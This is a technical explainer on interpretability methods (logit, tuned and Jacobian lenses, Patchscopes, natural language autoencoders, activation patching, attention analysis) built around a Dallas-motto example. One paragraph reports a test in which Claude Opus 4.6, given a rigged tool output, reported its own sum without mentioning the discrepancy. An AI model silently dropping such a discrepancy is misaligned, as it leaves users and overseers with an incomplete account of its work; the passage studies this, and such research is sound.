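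A model can compute something and then not use it. The bracket-matching transformers described earlier, for example, encoded nesting depth but hardly needed it. A model trained on ordinary text may do the same with Texas, because knowing a city's state helps with many predictions unrelated to mottos. It may write Texas into the vector at "Dallas" every time the city comes up, and then answer the motto question from a memorised link. If Texas is just as readable in a sentence about the weather in Dallas, finding it in the motto question is not evidence that the model computed it to answer that question. Finding out whether the answer depends on Texas requires an intervention.

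### Three lenses

A probe finds only what the researcher has labelled, and it has no output for the two states set aside. A lens needs no labels and scores every token in the vocabulary. The three best-known lenses differ only in what they do to the vector before the model's own last step:

logit lens = unembed(norm(h))

tuned lens = unembed(norm(T · h + c))

Jacobian lens = unembed(norm(J · h))

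Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding.

The logit lens treats the vector h as if the forward pass ended there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the final vector is h plus everything that later layers add, and that the logit lens sets those additions to zero. This gives sensible results if a direction means much the same at the layer being read as at the final layer, which is roughly true of late layers and often false of early ones. The lens works reasonably well for GPT-2, but for BLOOM and OPT 125M the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

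*J-Space* (2026), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to a 34-layer version of Gemma 3. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the unstated intermediate step is "spider". Lower layers gave bland continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

The tuned lens has a learned correction for each layer, made up of the matrix T and the vector c. Belrose and colleagues train these to match the lens's output to the model's final output as closely as possible over a large body of text. Because the training target is the model's own output rather than a researcher's labels, the lens is unlikely to learn facts that the model lacks. It predicts the final output much better than the logit lens does.

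This is the wrong goal for finding Texas, though, because training rewards the tuned lens for showing "Friendship" even at a layer where the model has only worked out the state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question that requires identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the paper's own lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model.

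The tuned lens can show an answer that the model has not yet computed because some early signals accompany the answer without leading to it. Take a made-up case. A signal s in the vector at "is" reflects that the text is about Texas, while "Austin" reaches that position only later, when a head copies it from "Dallas". Let s and the final score a for "Austin" each be 0 or 1, with each equal to 1 in half of all texts, and let them agree in 90% of texts. Then:

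regression slope = (average a when s is 1) − (average a when s is 0) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

derivative = change in a when only s changes = 0

A lens fitted by regression will raise "Austin" whenever s is present. The derivative is zero because s does nothing to bring "Austin" about.

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built the Jacobian lens from derivatives in July 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer ℓ they compute:

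J = average of ∂h(final, *t′*) / ∂h(ℓ, *t*), over prompts, positions *t*, and positions *t′* at or after *t*

The method used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each to compute one matrix J per layer, which maps that layer's vector h to the final layer. For Sonnet 4.5, the mapping stopped one layer short because including the last layer sometimes added noise. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

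Averaging over contexts separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In the Dallas prompt, a small push towards Texas may raise the score of "Friendship", because the prompt asks for a motto. In other prompts, the same push may raise the score of "Austin" or the name of a governor. Averaging shrinks these effects because each occurs in only a few contexts. It leaves mostly the general effect of the push, which is to make the word "Texas" more likely.

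The average also covers later positions because a model can represent a concept long before it writes the word. "Texas" is an unlikely next word after "Dallas" in the motto prompt, but a text about Dallas may well mention Texas a few sentences later. A lens restricted to the next token could miss it. Gurnee and colleagues also tried counting only the current position, or only later ones, and got qualitatively similar results, so this choice probably doesn't matter much.

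Derivatives and regression are more closely related than the made-up case suggests. By Stein's lemma, the average derivative equals the regression slope if the activations are normally distributed and the output depends on nothing else. Gurnee and colleagues note that neither condition holds exactly in a transformer. The second fails in the made-up case because "Austin" comes from another position. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives how nonlinearity and non-normal activations make the Jacobian lens differ from the best linear readout.

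Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and substantial on four other kinds, including multilingual prompts and poetry. The tuned lens came last, although it was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, a test on which the Jacobian lens did worst.

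So for two-hop questions the logit lens is not much worse, and it needs no fitting. The Jacobian lens may show the intermediate at an earlier layer, though. On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed any form of the word. The gap also depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) picks out one state in which the Jacobian lens gave a probability of 0.54 to a sport the text avoided naming, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation. In Huginn-0125, a looped transformer, the logit lens already showed the right word, though weakly.

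A researcher interested only in Texas can ignore the ranking and track the score for Texas. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that this score is the dot product of h with a fixed direction, up to a scaling factor. The Jacobian lens therefore provides a linear probe for every token, with directions computed from derivatives instead of learned from labels. Those derivatives are averaged over many texts, so they don't show whether the model uses Texas in this prompt.

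### Putting a vector into words

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use a language model to translate vectors into text. They take a vector from one prompt, insert it in place of a word in a second prompt, and let the model continue. For example, they can check whether a country's capital can be extracted from the country's vector by inserting that vector in place of X in "The capital of X is". The researcher chooses the second prompt, the position and layer where the vector is inserted, any transformation of it, and the model that receives it, which can be a more capable one. The logit and tuned lenses are special cases in which the vector goes straight to the last layer.

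One Patchscope follows how a model works out a name. At the last word of "Alexander the Great", its descriptions referred to Great Britain in early layers, then to the Great Depression, and finally to Alexander. Patchscopes, which used no training data, beat trained probes on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense and did about as well on five others.

The drawback is that the receiving model keeps computing after the vector is inserted. If the researcher inserts the vector for "Dallas" into "The state containing X is", the model may then look up Texas itself. A correct reply shows that the vector was enough to find Texas, but not that it already contained Texas. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can add information in this way. Inserting the vector at a late layer should reduce the risk, because fewer layers remain for a lookup.

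Natural language autoencoders produce longer descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns the vector h into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance between the two vectors, on the idea that a text which allows a good reconstruction must contain much of what was in h. The usual measure of success is:

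variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − mean of h‖²)

Always guessing the average vector scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool returned 492, and then relied on its own answer. A separate analysis of the model's internal features supported this.

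The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal is at fault, because good reconstruction shows only that a text picks out the right vector, which it can do while describing the vector wrongly. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this. A vector's description beat descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four falsified claims only 56% to 64% of the time,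 where chance is 50%.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims the verbaliser makes, although they found that long training can hurt performance on some auditing tests. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the verbaliser to describe the whole range of vectors that fit a text instead of a single vector, which curbs the growth of invented claims during training. Neither change removes a difficulty specific to factual recall. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model, so it may also have stored the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and it could add Texas to its description of a vector that contained only Dallas.

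### False positives and false negatives

An error can make Texas seem present when it is absent, or absent when it is present:

| Source of error | Effect on the search for Texas | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learns the task from its labels | False positive | Control task, and cities left out of training |
| The describing model adds what it knows | False positive | Insertion at a late layer, or a lens |
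| The researcher searches many words | False positive | Counts on prompts about other states |
| The tuned lens skips ahead | False negative for Texas, false positive for the answer | Another lens |
| The name has several tokens | False negative | A lens built for whole words |
| Early layers are noisy | Mostly false negatives | A probe at the same layer |

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it shows words of several tokens only in pieces. Where the model was representing blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues found "black", and for photosynthesis they found "phot". On 126 multi-hop prompts, the lens recovered far fewer intermediates when their names had several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the model's activations just before each word was due. This lens worked equally well for names of one to four tokens, but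 it sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate, as the tuned lens does.

The Jacobian lens mostly shows noise in roughly the first third of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the lens is most informative in Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether earlier layers lack the concepts it shows in later layers or hold them in a form it cannot read. If "Texas" first appears in the lens at layer 14, the model may therefore have identified the state some layers earlier.

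Even in the middle layers, a model can use information that the lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with two different questions. The word "past" appeared in the lens when they asked when the events took place. It never appeared when they asked for the next word, but the model still continued in the right tense, so it evidently took the tense into account both times.

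False positives are easy to find when there are many tokens to search. The top ten tokens at each of 32 layers and eight positions make 2,560 entries for a single prompt, and some are bound to look relevant by chance. Noise adds to the problem. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a version of the Jacobian lens by Yan and colleagues that uses only the pairs of positions with the strongest effects. This version removed some irrelevant tokens and showed some intermediate concepts earlier.

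For the motto questions, the researcher can choose the word, layers and position in advance, then count how often "Texas" reaches the lens's top ten for cities in Texas and for cities in Utah. If "Texas" appears there for eight of ten Texan cities and for none in Utah, the lens is probably detecting the city's state. If it also appears for six of the ten Utah cities, it may appear only because the prompt mentions a state.

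## Activation patching

Activation patching is a standard way to test whether a model's answer depends on a particular activation, such as the vector at the token "Dallas". A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces that activation with the one from the same place in a run on a different prompt, and measures how much the answer changes.

### One patch, step by step

She starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, here the city:

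- Clean prompt: "The motto of the state containing Dallas is" (answer: "Friendship")
- Corrupted prompt: "The motto of the state containing Provo is" (answer: "Industry")

Although the Provo prompt is called "corrupted", it is an ordinary prompt that the model should also answer correctly. Researchers usually discard pairs where the model answers the clean prompt incorrectly, as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) does, because the clean run then contains no correct answer to restore.

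She then runs the model three times. In the clean run, she saves every activation. In the corrupted run, she records the output as a baseline. In the patched run, the model processes the Provo prompt again, but after layer 12 she replaces the vector at "Provo" with the saved vector from "Dallas". The later layers then compute with the replacement vector.

Her measure is the logit of "Friendship" minus the logit of "Industry". Suppose it is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +2.5 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express such a change as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

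recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result completely. She repeats the patched run for other layers and positions, and averages over many pairs of cities. In a 32-layer model, only the 64 vectors at the city and at "is" are worth patching, because the earlier ones are identical in both runs. The averages might look like this (all figures invented):

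| Patched vector | After layer 2 | After layer 12 | After layer 20 | After layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the city | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| At "is" | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The two values of 1.00 are not very informative. After layer 2, the vector at the city encodes little more than the city's name, so replacing it is almost the same as changing the city in the prompt. After layer 30, the vector at "is" practically contains the answer. The useful information is in the middle layers, where the city's vector stops mattering and the vector at "is" starts to matter.

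Even there, the 0.75 doesn't show that the vector contained Texas. As with Patchscopes, the vector may have contained only Dallas, and later layers may have worked out Texas from it. Or the vector may already have contained the motto. To test whether it contained a finished answer, she can take the vector at "Dallas" from the prompt about the state's capital and put it into the Provo motto prompt. If the model answers "Austin", the vector already contained the answer. If it answers "Friendship", which is wrong for both original prompts, the vector supplied the city or the state, and the second hop came afterwards.

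A patching experiment also needs controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) has a good set. The experimenters used 128 questions to choose which layers to patch, then tested those layers on 512 others. They also replaced activations with themselves, which should change nothing. Finally, they applied random changes of the same size as the real patch, to show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations at all.

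### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Activation patching can only detect components that behave differently on the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model represents the language, patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" shows what selects the attribute. Similarly, the Dallas and Provo prompts cannot reveal a component that recognises a request for a motto, however important it is, because it does the same thing in both.

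Some experiments add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of using a second prompt. The causal tracing experiment on stored facts, described in a later section, used this method. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped subjects on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they restored MLP activations at the subject's last token, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but hardly at all with swapped subjects. Across their settings for that model, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

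Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts more than the model's recall of a fact. Their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name, Mary, and on normal prompts they give it an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct this attention recovered the full effect when the name had been swapped for another (1.04), but only about half of it when noise had been added (0.49). The noise had therefore disrupted mechanisms that the experiment relied on.

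Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise whenever suitable words exist, though they don't conclude that results obtained with noise are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. The choice of which word to swap also affected the results. Patching found at most one of the three main name-copying heads when they changed the repeated name, but nearly all versions of the method found all three when they changed the original two names.

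### Restoring an answer or breaking it

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which ones are enough to restore the answer. Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones the model needs to produce the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, and warn that one is not simply the reverse of the other.

Suppose the clean prompt asks for the motto of the state containing a Texas city, and the corrupted prompt is "The capital of the state containing Provo is", which changes both the state and the request. The clean answer, "Friendship", requires both Texas and the request for a motto. Restoring only Texas in the corrupted run gives "Austin", and restoring only the request gives "Industry", so each part seems not to matter. Yet breaking either one in the clean run loses the answer. Suppose instead that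 the prompts differ only in the state, and that two heads both carry Texas to the last position, where either is enough. Restoring one head then recovers the answer, while breaking one has no effect.

| | Restore one part | Break one part |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts needed | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either part enough | Answer restored | No effect |

A patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the relevant information was elsewhere. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, teaches that conclusion, but the table gives two other explanations for an unchanged output.

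Researchers can also read too much into a successful patch. A vector saved from layer 20 of the clean run reflects everything that layers 1 to 20 computed from the clean prompt, so restoring it can bring back the answer without restoring any of the earlier components. The patch shows that the information passes through that point, but the rest of the mechanism may lie anywhere before or after it. To follow the route between two components, researchers use path patching, a more selective version of the technique that is part of circuit analysis.

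### Measuring the change

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. Components add to logits, and the same addition can have very different effects on a probability. If there are only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 takes the probability of "Friendship" from 0.2% to 1.8%, while raising it from −1 to +1 takes it from 27% to 73%. Judged by probability, a component that added 2 to the logit difference would look unimportant in the first case and decisive in the second.

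Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the task with John and Mary, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 after the swap, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of at least 0.027. Patching a head already known to work against the right name lowered the probability by only 0.022, so the head was detected with the logit difference but not with probability.

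The choice of metric can affect where a fact seems to be processed. When subjects were swapped in GPT-2 XL, the MLP effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

The logit difference can count damage as partial recovery. If a patch damages the model so badly that both mottos get the same logit, the difference rises from −2 to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.33. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal the damage.

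Researchers sometimes patch several neighbouring layers at once because the effect of each is small. In GPT-2 XL, using noise to corrupt the input and probability to measure the effect, patching windows of three, five and ten MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing the single-layer effects. The layers may be doing something together that none does alone, or the larger patch may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, a peak at layer 15 from a ten-layer window is evidence about the window as a whole rather than layer 15 in particular.

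### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it for another. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Mean ablation is usually better, because the component may never output zero and later layers may rely on its usual output. Some researchers also use the term "resample ablation" for patching in an activation from another prompt.

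Ablation is less specific than patching between matched prompts. If removing an MLP layer stops the model from answering "Friendship", the layer may have looked up the motto, or it may have been needed to process English at all. Ablation is more useful for testing a finished explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set every neuron outside a proposed circuit to its average activation and check that the remaining neurons still do the task.

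### Estimating many patches at once

Single neurons make patching expensive. A model with 32 layers of 14,000 neurons each would need almost 900,000 patched runs to test every neuron at just two positions, for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

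The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes when the activation changes slightly. The estimate assumes that this rate is constant from the corrupted value to the clean one.

Gradient-based estimates of a patch's effect are often inaccurate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run, and only the part above 3 affects later layers. Patching in the clean value changes the output by 2. The estimate multiplies the change in activation, 4, by the gradient at the starting value of 1. A slight increase there changes nothing, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is also 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this failure and a common remedy, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two values. In this example, the gradient is 0 for half the way and 1 for the other half, so the estimate is 4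 × 0.5 = 2, which is correct.

Averaging gradients over several points requires a backward pass for each point. Arora and colleagues compared a ten-pass version with RelP, which needs only one pass because it treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given prompt. RelP did better in almost all their settings.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature that matters, meaning how much the gradient changes along the way, was 2 to 66 times as large across the whole network as at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them worse. Using the curvature of the whole network, Zhang and Wang calculate a reliability score:

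reliability score = size of the curvature correction / size of the estimate

A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. One proposed method estimates every effect with little compute, then corrects only those with high scores. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a five-step version of the correction cut the error by up to 82%. A one-step correction would still miss the neuron in the example, because the curvature is also zero at the neuron's starting value.

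Another approach uses real patches to learn where the estimates go wrong. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that errors tended to recur from one prompt to the next. For factual completion in two Qwen models, corrections learned from a few exactly measured prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. They project that the corrections would save more computation than they require within a few thousand prompts. For sixty questions about mottos, running the real patches would be simpler.

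The estimates may not work in a new model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed layer normalisation, a commonly suspected cause of the errors, from GPT-2 Small, and the estimates did not improve. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and real effects in one robot-control model (r = 0.089).

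### Activations the model never produces

A patch can create a state that no prompt would produce. Even when the researcher copies a whole vector that the model computed for "Dallas", the vector at "is" may already contain information about Provo, so the later layers receive both. Changing only part of a vector can take the model further from its natural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three popular methods: patching along an average difference, patching through sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a vector as a few active features) and patching learned subspaces. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other. The resulting effects may come from a mechanism that the model never uses on natural prompts.

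The software library *reward-lens* (2026) is meant to detect this automatically. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average, relative to the normal spread, and flags distances above 2. It treats a flagged patch as spurious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. The distance threshold of 2 looks far too low for whole vectors. If activations are normally distributed, their typical distance is about the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers, so natural activations would be flagged too.

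Comparing a patch with one at a control position is a more convincing test of whether general disturbance explains its effect than checking that the patched activations resemble the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. This is weak evidence, because unpatched vectors from different trials were nearly all at least 0.997 similar to each other. The stronger evidence is that patches at the next token disturbed the activations about as much but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, which general disturbance would not explain.

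### Self-repair

Self-repair, in which a model compensates for a removed component, occurs in factual recall. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another layer made up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that the compensation was about 70%.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference. When the researcher removes it, later components contribute 2.1 more than before, so the logit difference falls by only 0.9. She can calculate the repair by comparing that fall with the loss of the head's direct contribution:

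self-repair = change in logit difference − change in the head's direct contribution = −0.9 − (−3) = 2.1

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. Many heads showed it, though it was incomplete. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them. Only the rescaling before the unembedding can compensate for those heads, so self-repair need not involve a dedicated backup component.

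If removing a head seems harmless, the researcher can check which later components contributed more after the removal, then remove them along with the head or hold them at their original values. Restoring patches also help because they can detect each of two components when either alone would be enough to restore the output.

### Directions and dormant pathways

To test for Texas without copying everything else about Dallas, a researcher can patch along a single direction v of length 1:

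patched vector = corrupted vector + (v · clean vector − v · corrupted vector) · v

A patch can swap only the component of an activation along a direction v. A researcher could take v from the average difference between the activations for Texan and Utahn cities, or train it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts v until the patch produces the desired answers.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an activation patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third number plus twice the second, which equals x. They call the first number's direction disconnected, because it has no effect on the output, and the second's dormant, because that number is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

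Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the sum of the first two directions, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third number, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The patch picked up a difference that has no effect on the output and wrote part of it into a pathway that the network never uses. This makes the patch appear to have found where the network stores its input.

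They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task. These figures show how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where more than 100% means that on average the preference reversed:

| What they patched | Neurons of one MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| A direction trained with DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
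| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, patching the trained direction had a large effect, although patching the whole activation did not shift the output the same way. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot affect the layer's output, eliminated most of the effect. MLP layers have many disconnected directions. This one maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. They considered the residual-stream direction genuine. They also found misleading directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching one could change the recalled city even though patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

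Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They noted that the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component responsible for nearly half the shift matters, because a few such components together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also objected that each direction for facts was trained and tested on a single pair, so it may represent nothing more than "give this answer". This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence patterns.

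The reply's main technical argument is that the test for illusions also rejects the toy network's third number, which is plainly the right place to patch. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5. However, they left the remaining direction at 0.45 of its original length, and the patching formula requires length 1. When the direction is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and the third number passes the test. The misleading direction also passes when rescaled, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works.

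Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made the disagreement easier to measure by always comparing a direction with the whole activation at the same place. In six small models, directions trained with the usual form of DAS moved the output significantly further than the whole activation did at 16,489 of 18,221 places. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole vector moves the logit difference by 1 and one direction in it moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. Training that rewards larger effects selects directions whose effects are partly cancelled by the rest of the activation.

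In one example, Tanyel and Ayvaz had Qwen2.5-0.5B judge a film review. Patching the whole vector at a verb produced about 10% of the effect of switching the entire review, while patching only the trained direction produced 86%. The direction worked mostly by making later heads attend more to the verb, and its effect fell to 9% when they froze the later attention weights. When they trained directions to match the effect of the whole vector, the excess over that effect largely disappeared. On most tasks, a direction computed as a simple average difference also stayed close to the whole-vector effect, so it is the safer choice for the Texas example.

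They leave open whether the excess is an illusion. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure, and patching does change the output. But the excess should not count as evidence for an explanation of how the model normally finds a motto. The comparison also has limits, because in the toy network the misleading direction and the whole activation both give 5. Choosing directions without looking at their effect on the answer also helps. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does this by looking for parts of the vector that vary independently.

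### A checklist for patching claims

Suppose a paper claims that a model represents Texas at "Dallas" after layer 12 and uses it to find the motto. A reader can ask:

- What differs between the two prompts, and does the model answer both correctly?
- Could the patch have copied the city's name or the finished answer instead of the state?
- Did the researchers both restore the answer and break it?
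- Do they report the two logits as well as their difference?
- Did they patch layer 12 alone or a window around it?
- Did they choose the layer on one set of cities and test it on another?
- How large is the effect of a random change of the same size?
- If they removed a component and nothing happened, did they check whether others compensated?
- If they used gradient estimates, did they run real patches for the largest effects and for a sample of the small ones?
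- If they patched a direction, how did they choose it, and does it have a larger effect than the whole vector?

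## Attention analysis and circuits

Suppose patching shows that the answer to the Dallas motto question depends on the vector at "Dallas" up to about layer 12, and on the vector at "is" from about layer 20. One or more attention heads between those layers must copy information from "Dallas" to "is". To explain the answer, researchers have to find those heads, work out what they copy, and connect them to the components that supply and use the information.

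### What attention weights show

Attention weights are easy to record and plot, and they show how strongly a head reads from each position. They don't show how much it copies from there, because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which can be long or short. Suppose a head at "is" gives 0.9 of its attention to the first word of the prompt and 0.1 to "Dallas", and that the value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 8 (invented figures):

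contribution of the first word = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

contribution of "Dallas" = 0.1 × 8 = 0.8

"Dallas" contributes about nine times as much, although a plot of the weights would suggest that the head almost ignores it.

Language models attend heavily to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this keeps models from mixing too much information between positions. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sink tokens have small value outputs in several models, including LLaMA and OLMo. But *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a small model whose sink has value vectors of normal size and broadcasts real content to other positions, so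 researchers can't simply disregard sinks.

Researchers were arguing about attention weights before most of this work on transformers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. One network classified a film review as negative with much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found very different weights, concentrated on words such as "was", that gave the same output. They also compared attention weights with gradient estimates of each word's effect. On film reviews the rank correlation was only about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. The difference matters for transformers too, because by the middle layers the vector at "Dallas" also reflects the words before it.

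Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example and had not shown that any trained model would produce the altered weights. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, a network forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one with learned weights.

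They then gave the learned weights to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, the network scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. On anaemia, however, it scored 0.932 with the alternative weights and 0.931 with the learned ones. The learned weights were therefore informative, but other weights sometimes worked just as well. Serrano and Smith (2019) similarly found in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention weights are a noisy predictor of importance.

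*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned networks with one attention mechanism. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and later heads can amplify, remove or leave unused what earlier ones copy. A plot of one head's attention weights is therefore even weaker evidence in a transformer, though it is still a quick way to choose which heads to test.

### Recovering a reasoning tree

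In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to recover whole chains of reasoning from attention. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to find, for example, the third-smallest of 16 numbers. In their proposed reasoning tree, the model first finds the three smallest numbers, then chooses the largest of those.

Their method, MechanisticProbe, takes the attention from the last token to each number and averages it over the heads in each layer. One classifier uses these averages to predict which numbers belong to the smallest three, and another predicts which of the three is the answer. Both are nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new pattern by comparing it with similar labelled ones and so have little capacity to learn the task themselves. The score compares the result F with the result from a model with random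 weights:

score = (F − F for the random model) / (1 − F for the random model)

The fine-tuned model scored 0.92 on the first step and 0.96 on the second. The first score was already high in early layers, while the second became high only around layer 10 of 12. This fits a two-step process, but the late result is weaker evidence than it appears. The model has to copy its answer from the list, so almost any method would produce attention to the right number near the end.

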